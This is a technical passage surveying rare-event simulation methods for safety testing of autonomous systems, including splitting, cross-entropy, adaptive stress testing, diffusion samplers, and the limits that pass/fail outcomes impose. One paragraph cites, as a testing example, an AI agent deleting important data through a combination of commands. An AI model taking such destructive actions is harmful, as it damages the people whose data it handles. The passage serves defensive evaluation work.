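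This calculation assumes that every level starts with 1,000 independent draws from the operating distribution beyond the last threshold. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, state this assumption of exact resampling and prove that the estimate is then right on average, however many runs the algorithm discards at a time. In practice, all 1,000 disturbances descend from about 100 survivors and still resemble them. If the steps of the walk are too small, the copies stay close together, and if the steps are too large, the algorithm rejects most of them and the copies rarely move. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) accounts for this correlation and finds splitting about 800 times as efficient as Monte Carlo testing at one in a million. The ratio in the idealised example is about 3,000, so the correlation reduces the gain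 by roughly a factor of four. Longer walks reduce the correlation, but every step requires another run of the system.

A tester rarely knows in advance which thresholds one run in ten will reach. The usual solution is to sort the 1,000 runs by score and set the next threshold at the score of the 100th most dangerous run, or at $\tau$ if $\tau$ is higher. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) shows that, with many runs, this has the same variance as using the best fixed thresholds. It introduces a small bias, but according to *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020), the bias is inversely proportional to the number of runs and seems negligible next to the random error.

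*Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) analyses the trade-off in choosing what share of runs to keep. Keeping one in a hundred would take three levels instead of six, but each level would have to estimate a smaller probability. With the same 6,000 runs, the idealised relative error would rise from 23 to 39 percent. If the share is as small as the failure probability, only one level remains and the method is Monte Carlo testing.

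Splitting uses the score only to sort runs and compare them with the threshold, so any change of scale that preserves the order leaves the result the same. But it needs a score that distinguishes between runs long before any of them fails. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) gives an example with a failure probability of $1.27 \times 10^{-10}$ and 3,000 samples per level. The first six levels contained no failures, and the next four contained 3, 6, 59 and 582. Over 100 repetitions, the estimates averaged $1.18 \times 10^{-10}$, but single estimates were typically far off, with a relative error of 74 percent. Monte Carlo testing would need about 14 billion runs to achieve the same relative error.

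### The cross-entropy method

Splitting produces a collection of failures, but no formula for the distribution they come from. The *cross-entropy method* fits one. The tester chooses a family of distributions $q_\theta$, such as normal distributions with an adjustable mean, and looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal $q^\ast$. "Closest" means the member under which failures drawn from $q^\ast$ have the highest average log-density. The tester cannot draw from $q^\ast$, so each round draws $n$ disturbances from the current proposal and solves

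$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\max_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{c(x_i) \le \gamma_k\}\, \frac{f(x_i)}{q_{\theta_k}(x_i)}\, \log q_\theta(x_i).$$

The indicator selects the most dangerous runs, and the ratio $f/q$ is the usual importance weight. For a normal proposal with a fixed spread, the solution is the weighted average of the disturbances in the selected runs.

The score enters through $\gamma_k$, an intermediate threshold. Its value is the score that a chosen fraction of the runs, often between 1 and 20 percent, reach or fall below, but never less than the real threshold $\tau$:

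$$\gamma_k = \max\big(\tau,\; \text{the chosen quantile of the scores}\big).$$

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to a self-driving car on a motorway, using the lowest time-to-collision in each run as the score. The printed algorithm sets $\gamma_k$ to the minimum of the quantile and $\tau$. This must be a mistake, because the paper's text requires $\gamma_k$ to be at or above $\tau$. In the early rounds the quantile is far above $\tau$, so the minimum would be $\tau$. The algorithm would then discard every run that did not fail, and if none failed, it would have no runs left to use for refitting.

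In the sensor example, with normal proposals of standard deviation 1 and the most dangerous tenth of runs kept, the proposal moves quickly. The runs kept in the first round exceed 1.28 and average 1.75, which becomes the new mean. In the second round, the kept runs exceed 3.04. Their plain average is 3.51, but the weights lower it to 3.32 because smaller errors are more common in real use. In the third round, they exceed 4.60, and the mean moves to 4.80. In the fourth round, a tenth of the runs exceed 6.08, well past the failure point of 4.75. The maximum therefore sets the threshold at 4.75, which keeps all the failures, about half of the runs, instead of only the most extreme tenth. The mean settles at 4.95. If each refit were exact, another 1,000 runs from this final proposal would estimate the failure probability to within about 7 percent.

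That is better than the 23 percent from splitting, for a similar total number of runs, but only because a shifted normal distribution happens to suit this failure region well. The cross-entropy method can do no better than the closest member of the family of distributions the tester chose.

O'Kelly and colleagues move the proposal only part of the way to the new solution at each refit, so one unlucky batch affects it less. They also take their final proposal from the round with the lowest quantile of scores, which may not be the last round. When failures are common enough to appear in the first batch, the intermediate thresholds are unnecessary, which is why Zhao and colleagues could refit their cut-in proposal to failed runs alone.

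### Adaptive stress testing

The methods so far treat a sequence of disturbances as one object, whereas *adaptive stress testing* chooses the disturbances one step at a time. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) formulates the search as a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of an agent that repeatedly observes a state, acts and receives a reward. The agent is an adversary whose actions are the disturbances, such as wind, sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. The state $s_t$ is the state of the simulator, which includes the system under test. Reinforcement learning trains the adversary to maximize its total reward.

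The reward has three cases:

$$r = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure,} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one,} \\ \log f(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step,} \end{cases}$$

where $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the miss distance. The logarithms make the sum over the steps equal to the logarithm of the product, so among failing runs the one with the highest total reward is the most likely one. The score $d$ enters only once, at the end of a run that did not fail. A severe crash earns no more than a mild one.

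The bonus $R_E$ has to be large enough for a failing run to outscore a near miss. Suppose the log-probabilities of a failing run sum to −80, and those of a run that misses by 10 m sum to −60. With $R_E = 0$, subtracting the miss distance gives totals of −80 and −70, so the adversary would learn to produce the near miss. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) therefore penalises every run that ends without a failure. In its example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, the penalty is 100,000 plus 10,000 times the distance in metres between the car and the pedestrian. The near miss now totals about −200,000, while the failing run still totals −80. The penalty for missing by 5 m is 50,000 smaller than for missing by 10 m, which steers the adversary towards a collision before it has found one.

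Koren and colleagues measure the distance at the end of the run, so a car that passes half a metre from the pedestrian and then drives on for 30 m gets nearly the same penalty as one that never came close. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* avoids this problem by using the smallest distance during the run.

Lee and colleagues train the adversary with *Monte Carlo tree search*. The algorithm builds a tree in which every path is a sequence of disturbances, and records for every branch the average total reward $Q$ of the runs that passed through it. At each fork it follows the branch with the highest value of

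$$Q + \kappa \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$

where $N$ is the number of visits to the fork and $n$ the number of times the search has taken that branch. The second term draws the search to branches that it has rarely tried. When a run leaves the tree, random disturbances complete it. The miss distance at the end raises or lowers $Q$ for every choice that led there, so a branch can attract more runs because its runs came close, even if none failed. Other versions train a neural network to choose the disturbances. Lee and colleagues also run two simulators side by side, one with a new system and one with an older one, and reward disturbances that make only the new one fail.

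### Diffusion-based failure sampling

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) raises the difficulty in steps, as splitting does, but uses a much more flexible proposal. The proposal is a *diffusion model*, the type of neural network behind many image generators. Training gradually adds noise to each example until only noise is left, and the network learns to reverse each step. It can then turn fresh noise into new examples that resemble the old ones. Here, the examples are sequences of disturbances. The network also takes a score as an input, so the tester can request a sequence that should lead to a given miss distance.

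The tester first draws disturbances from the operating distribution, runs the system on them and trains the model on the results. The first threshold is the score at or below which the least safe half of the runs fall, or $\tau$ if $\tau$ is higher. In each later round, the tester picks target scores at random between $\tau$ and the current threshold, uses the model to generate a disturbance sequence for each, and runs the system to find the real scores. The tester then lowers the threshold in the same way, adds the new runs to the data and retrains the model on those at or below the previous threshold. The process stops when the threshold reaches $\tau$.

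Asking the model for a range of scores, not only failures, matters because the early data contain few runs close to failure, and the model would have to extrapolate a long way. The real scores also correct the model. If it was asked for a gap of 2 m and the run produced 9 m, the sequence is labeled 9 in the training data. Sorting the runs requires only a ranking, but the labels make this method also sensitive to the scale of the score. The labels also speed up the search. On a two-variable test problem, Delecki and colleagues needed about eight rounds without them and four with them.

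Unlike the cross-entropy method, the algorithm does not apply importance weights to the runs it keeps. If the model generates one kind of failure too often, those failures enter the next round's training data in the same proportion. The trained model may therefore only approximate the real frequencies of different failures, and estimating a failure probability would take a further step.

### Collapse onto one kind of failure

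A search can follow the score to one failure and miss others, a problem known as *mode collapse*. Suppose the system in the sensor example also fails when the error is below −4.5, because of a fault that gives no warning, so the score for negative errors stays at 4.75 until the failure occurs. This failure has a probability of 3.4 in a million, more than three times that of the first. Splitting keeps the 100 runs with the lowest scores, all with errors above 1.28, and almost certainly discards every run with a negative error in the first round. It then estimates a failure probability of one in a million, although the true probability is 4.4 in a million, and the formula for the relative error still gives 23 percent. This example breaks the assumption, stated in *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations*, that the region below each threshold gradually takes on the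 shape of the true failure region.

The cross-entropy method can also go wrong when the score gives warning of every failure. Delecki and colleagues use a test problem with two standard normal variables in which the system fails if the second is at least 3 and the first is either at least 3 or at most −3, so the failures lie in two separate corners. The best single normal distribution is centred midway between them, at about (0, 3.3), where the system does not fail, so it has to be very wide to reach either corner. A mixture of two normal distributions could cover both, but a fit based on few runs can place both components in the same corner. In Delecki and colleagues' experiments, even such a mixture missed more than half of the failure region on several problems.

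Adaptive stress testing and the optimisers are partly meant to converge on one failure, since the most likely failure is a single sequence. This becomes a problem when a tester treats the failures these methods find as a survey of what can go wrong. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the failures from adaptive stress testing of a truck followed a similar pattern, whereas diffusion-based sampling found more varied failures but needed more computation. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the adversary may not even find the most likely failure, because it can settle on a local optimum.

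One response is to collect more information before narrowing the search to one region. In *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss (2021) fits a surrogate model to every run in the cross-entropy method, including those the method would discard. The surrogate predicts the scores of many more disturbances with almost no computation, and the method refits its proposal distribution to these predictions as well as the runs. A second version replaces the single proposal distribution with a mixture.

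Eshra and Papakonstantinou (2025), in *Gradient-Free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation*, add a discovery stage. After some ordinary draws, this stage samples from a distribution proportional to the reciprocal of the operating density, which favours unlikely disturbances. The samples move outwards until enough of them have reached failures. Random walks then start from these failures, and separate walks can explore different regions.

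Another option is to search in different coordinates. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, train a *normalizing flow*, a reversible neural network that maps a complicated distribution of simulation outcomes onto a plain normal one. Failure regions that are far apart in the original coordinates can be easier to cover with a simple proposal in the new ones. They also construct a graded score by drawing the smallest ellipsoid around known failures, or around corner points that the tester specifies, and measuring the distance to it in the new coordinates. With several kinds of failure, they draw an ellipsoid around each and use the distance to the nearest. This works well for kinds of failure that the tester already knows about, but a kind without an example has no ellipsoid, so the score doesn't guide the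 search toward it. Training the flow also takes many simulations, 100,000 for a simple robot and 500,000 for a racing car.

Diffusion models can represent many separate failure regions at once, but they still depend on what is in the training data. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares one with the cross-entropy method on four intersection scenarios. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method missed two regions that contained many of the true failures. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* reports a problem with training a single diffusion model on four such scenarios together. Collisions with vehicles from the north were much more frequent, so they dominated the data and the model overlooked the other directions. Training one model per scenario solved the problem, but this required knowing which direction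 each vehicle had come from. Kinds of failure that nobody has yet identified can't be separated in this way.

### Weights in many dimensions

Importance sampling has a further difficulty with long tests. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* notes that the variance of the estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions. This happens even if most of the dimensions are irrelevant. Suppose the cross-entropy method has found the right proposal for the sensor error, but the disturbance has $d$ further components, also standard normal, that make no difference to the outcome. The proposal should leave their means at zero. If it misplaces each mean by $\varepsilon$, each component multiplies the average squared weight of the failing runs by $e^{\varepsilon^2}$. Together they multiply it, and roughly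 the number of runs needed, by

$$e^{d\varepsilon^2}.$$

When a refit averages 100 equally weighted runs, we should expect an error of 0.1, since the standard error of such an average is $1/\sqrt{100}$. Delecki and colleagues' test problems have 96 dimensions for a car at an intersection, 400 for a lunar lander and 1,200 for an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system. An error of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would multiply the number of runs by 2.6 for the car, 55 for the lander and about 160,000 for the F-16.

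A few runs then have such large weights that they determine almost the whole estimate. The tester can detect this from the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative. O'Kelly and colleagues reduce the variance by restricting the search space. They also calculate with the logarithms of the weights, which prevents numerical errors but doesn't reduce the variance.

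*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* proposes a more fundamental change. Instead of fitting a distribution over whole sequences, the method learns a rule $q_\theta(x_t \mid s_t)$ that draws the next disturbance from the current state. The weight of a run is then

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{f(x_t \mid s_t)}{q_\theta(x_t \mid s_t)}.$$

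Every time step of every run helps train the same rule, so the number of quantities to fit does not grow with the length of the run. The same rule can also produce failures whose sequences look unrelated. In the paper's example, random torques push a pendulum while a controller balances it. The pendulum can fall left or right, which requires opposite sequences of torques, but the single rule of pushing it further in the direction it is already leaning covers both.

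A tester needs access to the simulator's state to use such a rule. The rule makes it easier to keep the error at each step small, but the errors still accumulate because the weight is a product over all the steps. If each step multiplies the average squared weight by 1.05, 200 independent steps multiply it by about 17,000.

The method keeps large weights out of the fitting stage as well. It maintains a set of runs and repeatedly proposes replacements, accepting or rejecting each with a probability based on the ratio of two weights, and then fits the rule to the current set without weighting it. With a strict pass/fail criterion, the weight of every safe run would be zero and the set could not move toward failure. The method therefore replaces the indicator with a smooth function of the score,

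$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{(c - \tau)/\beta}},$$

with $\beta$ at 0.01 in the experiments. For a safe run well above the threshold, lowering the score by 0.02 multiplies this value by $e^2$, or about seven. Here the size of the difference matters again, so the choice of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the score. The final estimate of the failure probability still uses the strict criterion.

Eshra and Papakonstantinou smooth the indicator in a similar way. Their random walks shrink the current disturbance slightly toward zero and add a fresh draw from the operating distribution, scaled to match. Because this step preserves a normal distribution in any number of dimensions, the share of accepted steps stays stable as the dimension grows. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) builds on splitting and describes replacing the random walks with an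 importance-sampling proposal at each level. This avoids correlation between copies but makes the estimate depend on weights again.

The simplest protection is to limit the weights. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski et al., 2026) draws a fraction $\alpha$ of the runs from a proposal aimed at failures and the rest from the operating distribution. The combined density is at least $(1-\alpha)$ times the operating density $f(x)$ everywhere, so no weight exceeds $1/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the limit is 2, and even a useless proposal leaves the estimate no noisier than Monte Carlo testing with half as many runs.

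Dietrich and colleagues also use the limit to derive an upper bound on the failure probability that holds with a chosen confidence for any number of runs. When the proposal fits the failures well, the gap between the bound and the estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$. But the bound includes a term that does not depend on how many failures occur. At 95 percent confidence and $\alpha = 0.5$, this term alone is about $17/n$, so certifying a failure probability below one in a million would take at least 17 million runs. Three million Monte Carlo runs without a failure are enough to certify the same probability.

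## Why pass/fail outcomes remove the guidance

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested simulated humanoids trained by a learning algorithm to stand without falling. After about 300,000 training episodes, a typical humanoid still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. The tester chose the starting posture and learned only whether the humanoid fell. Uesato and colleagues wrote that the cross-entropy method and subset simulation "would not work well" with this pass/fail outcome. They did not run either method, but the failure rate they reported is enough to work out how the methods would perform.

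### Cross-entropy and splitting with only two scores

A pass/fail outcome is still a score, but it has only two values. Give every failed run a 0 and every passing run a 1, with the failure threshold at zero. If the tester draws 5,000 disturbances from the operating distribution, the chance that none of them causes a failure is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{110{,}000}\right)^{5{,}000} \approx 0.956,$$

so about 96 percent of batches contain no failure. The cross-entropy method now looks for the score that the most dangerous tenth of the runs reach. Every run scored 1, so the cut-off is 1. Since every run is at or below the cut-off, the method treats all 5,000 as dangerous. The refitting formula then reduces to

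$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\max_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{f(x_i)}{q_{\theta_k}(x_i)}\, \log q_\theta(x_i),$$

whose solution is an estimate of the member of the family closest to the operating distribution $f$. The first refit therefore reproduces the distribution the tester started with, apart from sampling noise.

Finding a few failures isn't enough to guide the search. Suppose the system in the sensor example fails when the error exceeds 4.29, which happens about once in 110,000 runs. A tester who suspects large errors starts with a proposal centred at 1 instead of 0, and two or three of the 5,000 runs now fail. But 500 would have to fail to change the cut-off from "pass", so all 5,000 runs go into the refit, and the importance weights bring the mean back to about 0.

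Refitting the proposal to the failed runs alone saves little testing when failures are very rare. Zhao and colleagues did this for lane changes, where a batch of 5,000 runs would contain about 35 conflicts. If one run in 110,000 fails, the first failure takes 22 such batches on average, and collecting 100 failures takes about 11 million runs. Those runs are already enough for plain Monte Carlo testing to estimate the failure probability to within 10 percent.

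Smoothing the cut-off doesn't help either. *Bayesian improved cross entropy method for network reliability assessment* (Chan, Papaioannou and Straub, 2022) builds on a variant that smooths it with $\Phi(-c/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and lowers $\sigma$ from round to round. With only two scores, every passing run gets the same factor, $\Phi(-1/\sigma)$, so if all the runs pass, the factor has no effect on the fit. If one of the 5,000 runs fails, lowering $\sigma$ moves the fit from all the runs toward that one, because there are no near misses to fit in between.

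Multilevel splitting fails for a similar reason. Its intermediate levels are relaxed versions of the failure threshold, as *Reliability of Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017) puts it, and a pass/fail outcome leaves nothing to relax. Raising the threshold from 0 to anything below 1 changes nothing, and raising it to 1 admits every run. The product of conditional probabilities becomes

$$p = 1 \times 1 \times \dots \times 1 \times p,$$

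and the last factor is the original problem. In practice, the tester draws 1,000 disturbances, sorts them, and finds that the 100th most dangerous one passed. The next threshold is therefore "pass", all 1,000 survive, and the random walks accept every move that the operating distribution allows. The next level looks just like the first. If the tester sets the threshold to "fail" instead, there are no survivors to copy about 99 percent of the time, and the estimate is zero.

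The other search methods lose their guidance too. In simulated annealing, the difference between two passing runs is zero, so the acceptance probability is $e^0 = 1$ and the search wanders at random. An evolutionary algorithm has no basis for choosing one parent over another. In adaptive stress testing, a constant penalty in place of the miss distance leaves only the log-probabilities to distinguish passing runs. The adversary then learns to choose likely disturbances, which are mostly harmless to a reliable system. Bayesian optimisation does somewhat better. Its model predicts the same score everywhere, so only the uncertainty varies, and the search spreads its runs over untested regions. A search can do little else without a score, and the benefit of spreading out has a strict limit.

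### The needle in a haystack

Divide the possible disturbances into $M$ cells, exactly one of which causes a failure. Each cell is equally likely to be that one, and the result in one cell reveals nothing about the others except that a passing cell is not the one. A deterministic search then amounts to a fixed list of cells to try until one fails. If the list has no repeats, the failing cell is equally likely to be in any position on it, so the average number of tests is

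$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + M}{M} = \frac{M+1}{2}.$$

Choosing the list at random doesn't help, because all lists without repeats have the same average, and lists with repeats have a worse one. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) gives this result for every black-box algorithm, however much computing the algorithm does between tests, and credits it to Droste, Jansen and Wegener.

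Random testing that may repeat cells needs $M$ tests on average to find a single failing cell. With 110,000 cells, the best possible search needs about 55,000 tests, a little more than half as many. The whole gain comes from never testing the same cell twice. The gain shrinks if more than one cell fails. With $K$ failing cells scattered at random, the best search averages $(M+1)/(K+1)$ tests and random testing averages $M/K$, so for ten failing cells the best search is only about 10 percent faster.

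A graded score can greatly reduce the number of tests needed to find a failure. Suppose a test scenario has 17 switches, such as rain or no rain, and only one of the 131,072 combinations makes the system fail. With a pass/fail outcome, the best search needs about 65,500 tests on average. If each run instead returns the number of switches in the failing position, the tester can flip the switches one at a time, keep each flip that raises the count, and find the failure in at most 18 tests. The survey also covers a more informative score, in which each switch contributes a different power of two. One run then reveals the failing position of every switch, so the second run can produce the failure.

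This gap arises because nearly every test passes, so the tester learns almost nothing from each one. Identifying one combination takes 17 bits of information, and the first run provides about 0.00014 bits on average. If each test showed which half of the remaining combinations contained the failure, 17 tests would be enough to find it, even with only two possible outcomes. Pass/fail outcomes are therefore much less of a problem for a system that fails in a third of its runs than for one that fails once in 110,000.

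Real failures tend to cluster, though, because similar disturbances usually have similar effects. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, review evidence for this in numerical software, including a study of control functions for nuclear reactors in which virtually every fault affected one connected region of inputs. If one input passes, its neighbours probably pass too, so it makes sense to test farther away. Their method generates several random candidates and runs the one whose nearest earlier test is farthest away. On 12 programs with planted errors, it usually needed 30 to 50 percent fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure.

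Several different ways of spreading out the tests reached about the same limit, and Chen and Merkel proved why in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (2008). They assumed that the tester knows the exact size, shape and orientation of the failure region, but not its location, which is more than any real tester knows. The best strategy is then to test the points of a regular grid, spaced so that the region almost certainly contains one. On average the tester works through half of the grid before reaching that point, so even this strategy cannot reduce the number of tests by more than 50 percent. Clustering is much more valuable after the first failure, when the tester can explore around it using only pass/fail outcomes.

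A larger gain requires some assumption about where the failures are or how the system works. In the sensor example, a tester might assume that failures come from extreme errors and draw errors evenly between −6 and 6. About one run in seven then fails, compared with one in 110,000 under the operating distribution. This gain comes entirely from the assumption, which would make the search slower if the fault were in a narrow band around 0.3.

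In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, Waga (2020) instead assumes that a machine with a limited number of internal states can approximate the system. The tester records which of several simple statements are true at each time step and fits such a machine to the records. A program then searches the fitted machine for a sequence of inputs that breaks the rule, and the tester tries that sequence on the real system. If the system doesn't fail, the tester uses the result to improve the machine. This method can find failures using only yes/no observations, but it uses many of them in each run rather than a single verdict. A graded score still helped: the method broke more rules on average when Waga used temporal-logic robustness, rather than random tests, to look for places where the machine and the system disagreed.

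### Flags in programs and formal rules

Software testers have long known this difficulty as the *flag problem*. Many test-generation tools try to reach every branch of a program, guiding the search by a *branch distance*, which measures how close a condition came to being true. For the condition "x equals 100", the distance is the difference between x and 100, so an input of 90 is better than an input of 5. But programmers often store the result of a comparison in a true-or-false variable, called a flag, and test the flag later. The branch distance then shows only that the flag was false. In *Testability Transformation*, Harman describes the result as a possibly large plateau of low fitness and a possibly small plateau of high fitness, with no guide from one to the other. According to *Evolutionary testing in the presence of loop-assigned flags* (2004), evolutionary search then degenerates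 into random testing.

Text comparisons have the same effect. *Advanced White-Box Heuristics for Search-Based Fuzzing of REST APIs* (2023) gives the example of a program that checks whether its input is "Hello". The check returns "false" for both "ello" and "foo", although "ello" needs only one change to match and "foo" needs four. A *testability transformation* fixes this by rewriting the program to calculate the number of changes needed, without altering what the program does.

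Researchers disagree about how much these transformations help in practice, probably because they studied different kinds of code. In *Encoding the Certainty of Boolean Variables*, Vogl, Schweikl and Fraser (2021) replaced true-or-false variables in complex Java classes with numbers showing how firmly each value held. The search did better on branches that depended on these variables, but such branches were so rare that overall coverage hardly changed. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025), a study of 23 web services, found that plateaus dominated the search and that flags were a primary reason. In both cases the remedy requires the source code, which a black-box tester does not have.

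Sometimes the flag is in the safety rule instead of the system. Eddeland and colleagues consider the rule that a car's engine speed and road speed must both stay below their limits. Test engineers can write this rule in Simulink, a graphical modelling tool, as a chain of blocks that outputs 1 if the car keeps the rule and 0 if it breaks it. A falsification tool that uses only this output gets just two robustness values. If the engine limit is 4,500 revolutions per minute, a run that peaks at 4,490 gets the same value as one that peaks at 2,000. If the engineers write the rule directly in terms of the two speeds, the verdicts stay the same, but the first run has an engine margin of 10 and the second a margin of 2,500.

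Here the tester can remove the flag without looking inside the system under test, because the tester wrote the rule. Eddeland and colleagues built a program that works backwards through the rule's blocks and converts them into temporal logic. Rules about a stretch of time are harder to convert, since their Simulink versions contain loops. Writing out such a loop for a ten-second run with steps of a hundredth of a second produces a formula of more than 31,000 characters. The program therefore replaces common loop patterns with short formulas. It leaves other loops, and blocks that compute general functions, untranslated and uses only their outputs. A rule can then give a graded result for one quantity and only yes/no for another. For example, if the program translates only the part of a rule about engine speed, the search gets guidance on engine speed but none on road speed.

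### The perfect score

Some pass/fail flags have no underlying quantity. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* gives the example of an AI agent that deletes important data through a combination of commands. A tester can tell whether this happened, but has no natural measure of how close a harmless run came to it. The paper considers what the ideal score would be and why a tester cannot simply compute or learn it.

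The ideal score is the chance that the run will end in failure, given everything that has happened so far:

$$g(x_{1:t}) = P(\text{failure} \mid x_{1:t}).$$

Here higher values mean more danger. The ideal score equals 1 for a completed run that failed and 0 for one that passed. Before that, it is the average of its values one step later, weighted by how likely each next step is:

$$g(x_{1:t}) = \sum_u f(u \mid x_{1:t})\, g(x_{1:t}, u).$$

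For example, the counting program from *Causality-Aided Falsification* fails only if six numbers in a row are within 0.2 of zero. Each number has a one-in-five chance of that, so $g$ starts at $(1/5)^6$, or 1 in 15,625. It rises to 1 in 125 after three such numbers and 1 in 5 after five. It drops to zero after any number outside that range, because the run can no longer fail.

With this score, a tester could build the ideal proposal for importance sampling one step at a time. Each next step $u$ would get the probability

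$$q(u \mid x_{1:t}) = f(u \mid x_{1:t})\, \frac{g(x_{1:t}, u)}{g(x_{1:t})}.$$

Steps that make failure impossible get zero probability, so every run fails. When the tester multiplies the weights $f/q$ over the whole run, each intermediate value of $g$ appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. This leaves the starting value of $g$, which is the failure probability $p$, divided by the final value, which is 1. Every run therefore has weight $p$. In the counting program, the proposal would draw only numbers within 0.2 of zero, and six weights of 1/5 would multiply to 1 in 15,625.

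Anyone who can calculate the score at the start of a run already has the answer and doesn't need to search. The calculation requires summing over every possible continuation of the run. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, chooses each word or word fragment from a list of 50,257, so there are about $10^{47}$ possible outputs just ten words or fragments long. Learning the score from examples is no easier at first, because only about one in every $1/p$ ordinary runs fails. The paper concludes that training a model to predict the score is "a difficult rare-event problem in its own right".

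Researchers who study splitting had reached much the same conclusion. They call the ideal score the *committor*. *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2018) shows that it gives splitting the lowest possible variance when there are many runs, but notes that finding it usually means solving a partial differential equation, which is harder than estimating the probability of the rare event. According to *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (2022), the committor is unknown in most cases, so using it is infeasible in practice.

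However, an imperfect score can still be useful. According to *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (2021), the form of adaptive splitting it studies gives an estimate that is right on average with any score, and a worse score only increases the variance. The paper therefore uses an approximate committor, learned from data, to guide the splitting. This removes the circularity as long as the data contain some information about the route to failure, which ten thousand runs labeled "pass" do not.

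Splitting uses only the ranking of the runs, so a score that puts them in the right order is enough. In the counting program, a tester who can see the counter could rank the runs with no unsuitable numbers so far by their progress, and put all the others last. This ranking agrees with the perfect score at every step, and the tester can use it without knowing that $p$ is 1 in 15,625. The circularity argument rules out calculating the perfect score in general, but not finding a quantity that rises and falls with it. Finding one takes some understanding of how the failure happens and some view of the run in progress.

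For some systems, even the perfect score has only two values. If the conditions of an approach fully determine the image a runway detector receives, every choice of conditions has a failure probability of 0 or 1, and the run has no intermediate steps to score. The humanoid's falls, by contrast, also depend on chance events the tester can't see or control. Each starting posture therefore has its own probability of a fall, and a tester who knew these probabilities could rank the postures. Uesato and colleagues try to learn them with a failure predictor trained on earlier, weaker versions of the same agent. This requires another assumption about structure, that the weaker versions fail in related ways.

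### Whether an outcome is really binary

When the score is only pass or fail, Uesato and colleagues are right about the cross-entropy method. Running 300,000 episodes, as many as were used in training, would produce fewer than three falls on average, and none about 7 percent of the time. Three falls are too few to fit a distribution over the postures of a body with 21 degrees of freedom.

Their related claim that adaptive importance sampling in general does not work well with a binary signal is too broad. Moss and colleagues agree that the cross-entropy method does not, but they report that *population Monte Carlo*, which adapts its proposals without intermediate thresholds, works with both binary and graded outputs. But it often needs many runs, and with a pass/fail outcome it cannot adapt until some of them fail.

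A more serious objection is that the humanoid's outcome could have been graded. The experimenters counted a fall when its head dropped below a fixed height, so the simulator tracked head height throughout each episode, and the lowest value could have served as the score. In their second test, a car on a simulated race track failed when it hit a wall, which suggests the distance to the wall as a score. Uesato and colleagues reduced these measurements to pass or fail. They compared their method with random testing and with replaying the starting conditions of earlier failures, but not with splitting or the cross-entropy method using head height as the score.

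Head height might not have worked. A humanoid that starts in a crouch has a low head but may be stable, and one that starts upright may be about to topple. A good racing driver also passes close to the wall on purpose. The score might therefore rank starting conditions by something other than danger, and only an experiment could show whether it does. Uesato and colleagues also assumed so little because they wanted a method that would carry over to real-world tests, where a human supervisor may judge whether a run failed.

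*SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) provides the best evidence that many pass/fail outcomes are computed from numerical measurements. Robot benchmarks usually report only success rates, but they judge each attempt by comparing positions, angles or distances with fixed thresholds. The SPECOLA tool lists the quantities available in a simulator and lets the tester write the benchmark's own criteria as temporal-logic rules. It then calculates the robustness of each attempt while the robot is moving. The tool has adapters for nine simulators and benchmarks, and full monitoring lengthened the control loop by about 18 percent.

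In one task, a robot arm has to put a chocolate pudding in a basket. One attempt succeeded by 0.056 mm and another failed by 14.9 mm, although both left the pudding in much the same place, just inside the basket. In a second task, the robot has to put two mugs on two plates. A control model called π0.5 failed 5 of its 50 attempts, all by less than 4 mm and with both mugs resting on their plates each time. These margins would let a search method rank successful attempts by how close they came to failing, which a pass/fail label does not record. However, Mensah and Kress-Gazit use the margins to compare robots and do not test whether they guide a search.

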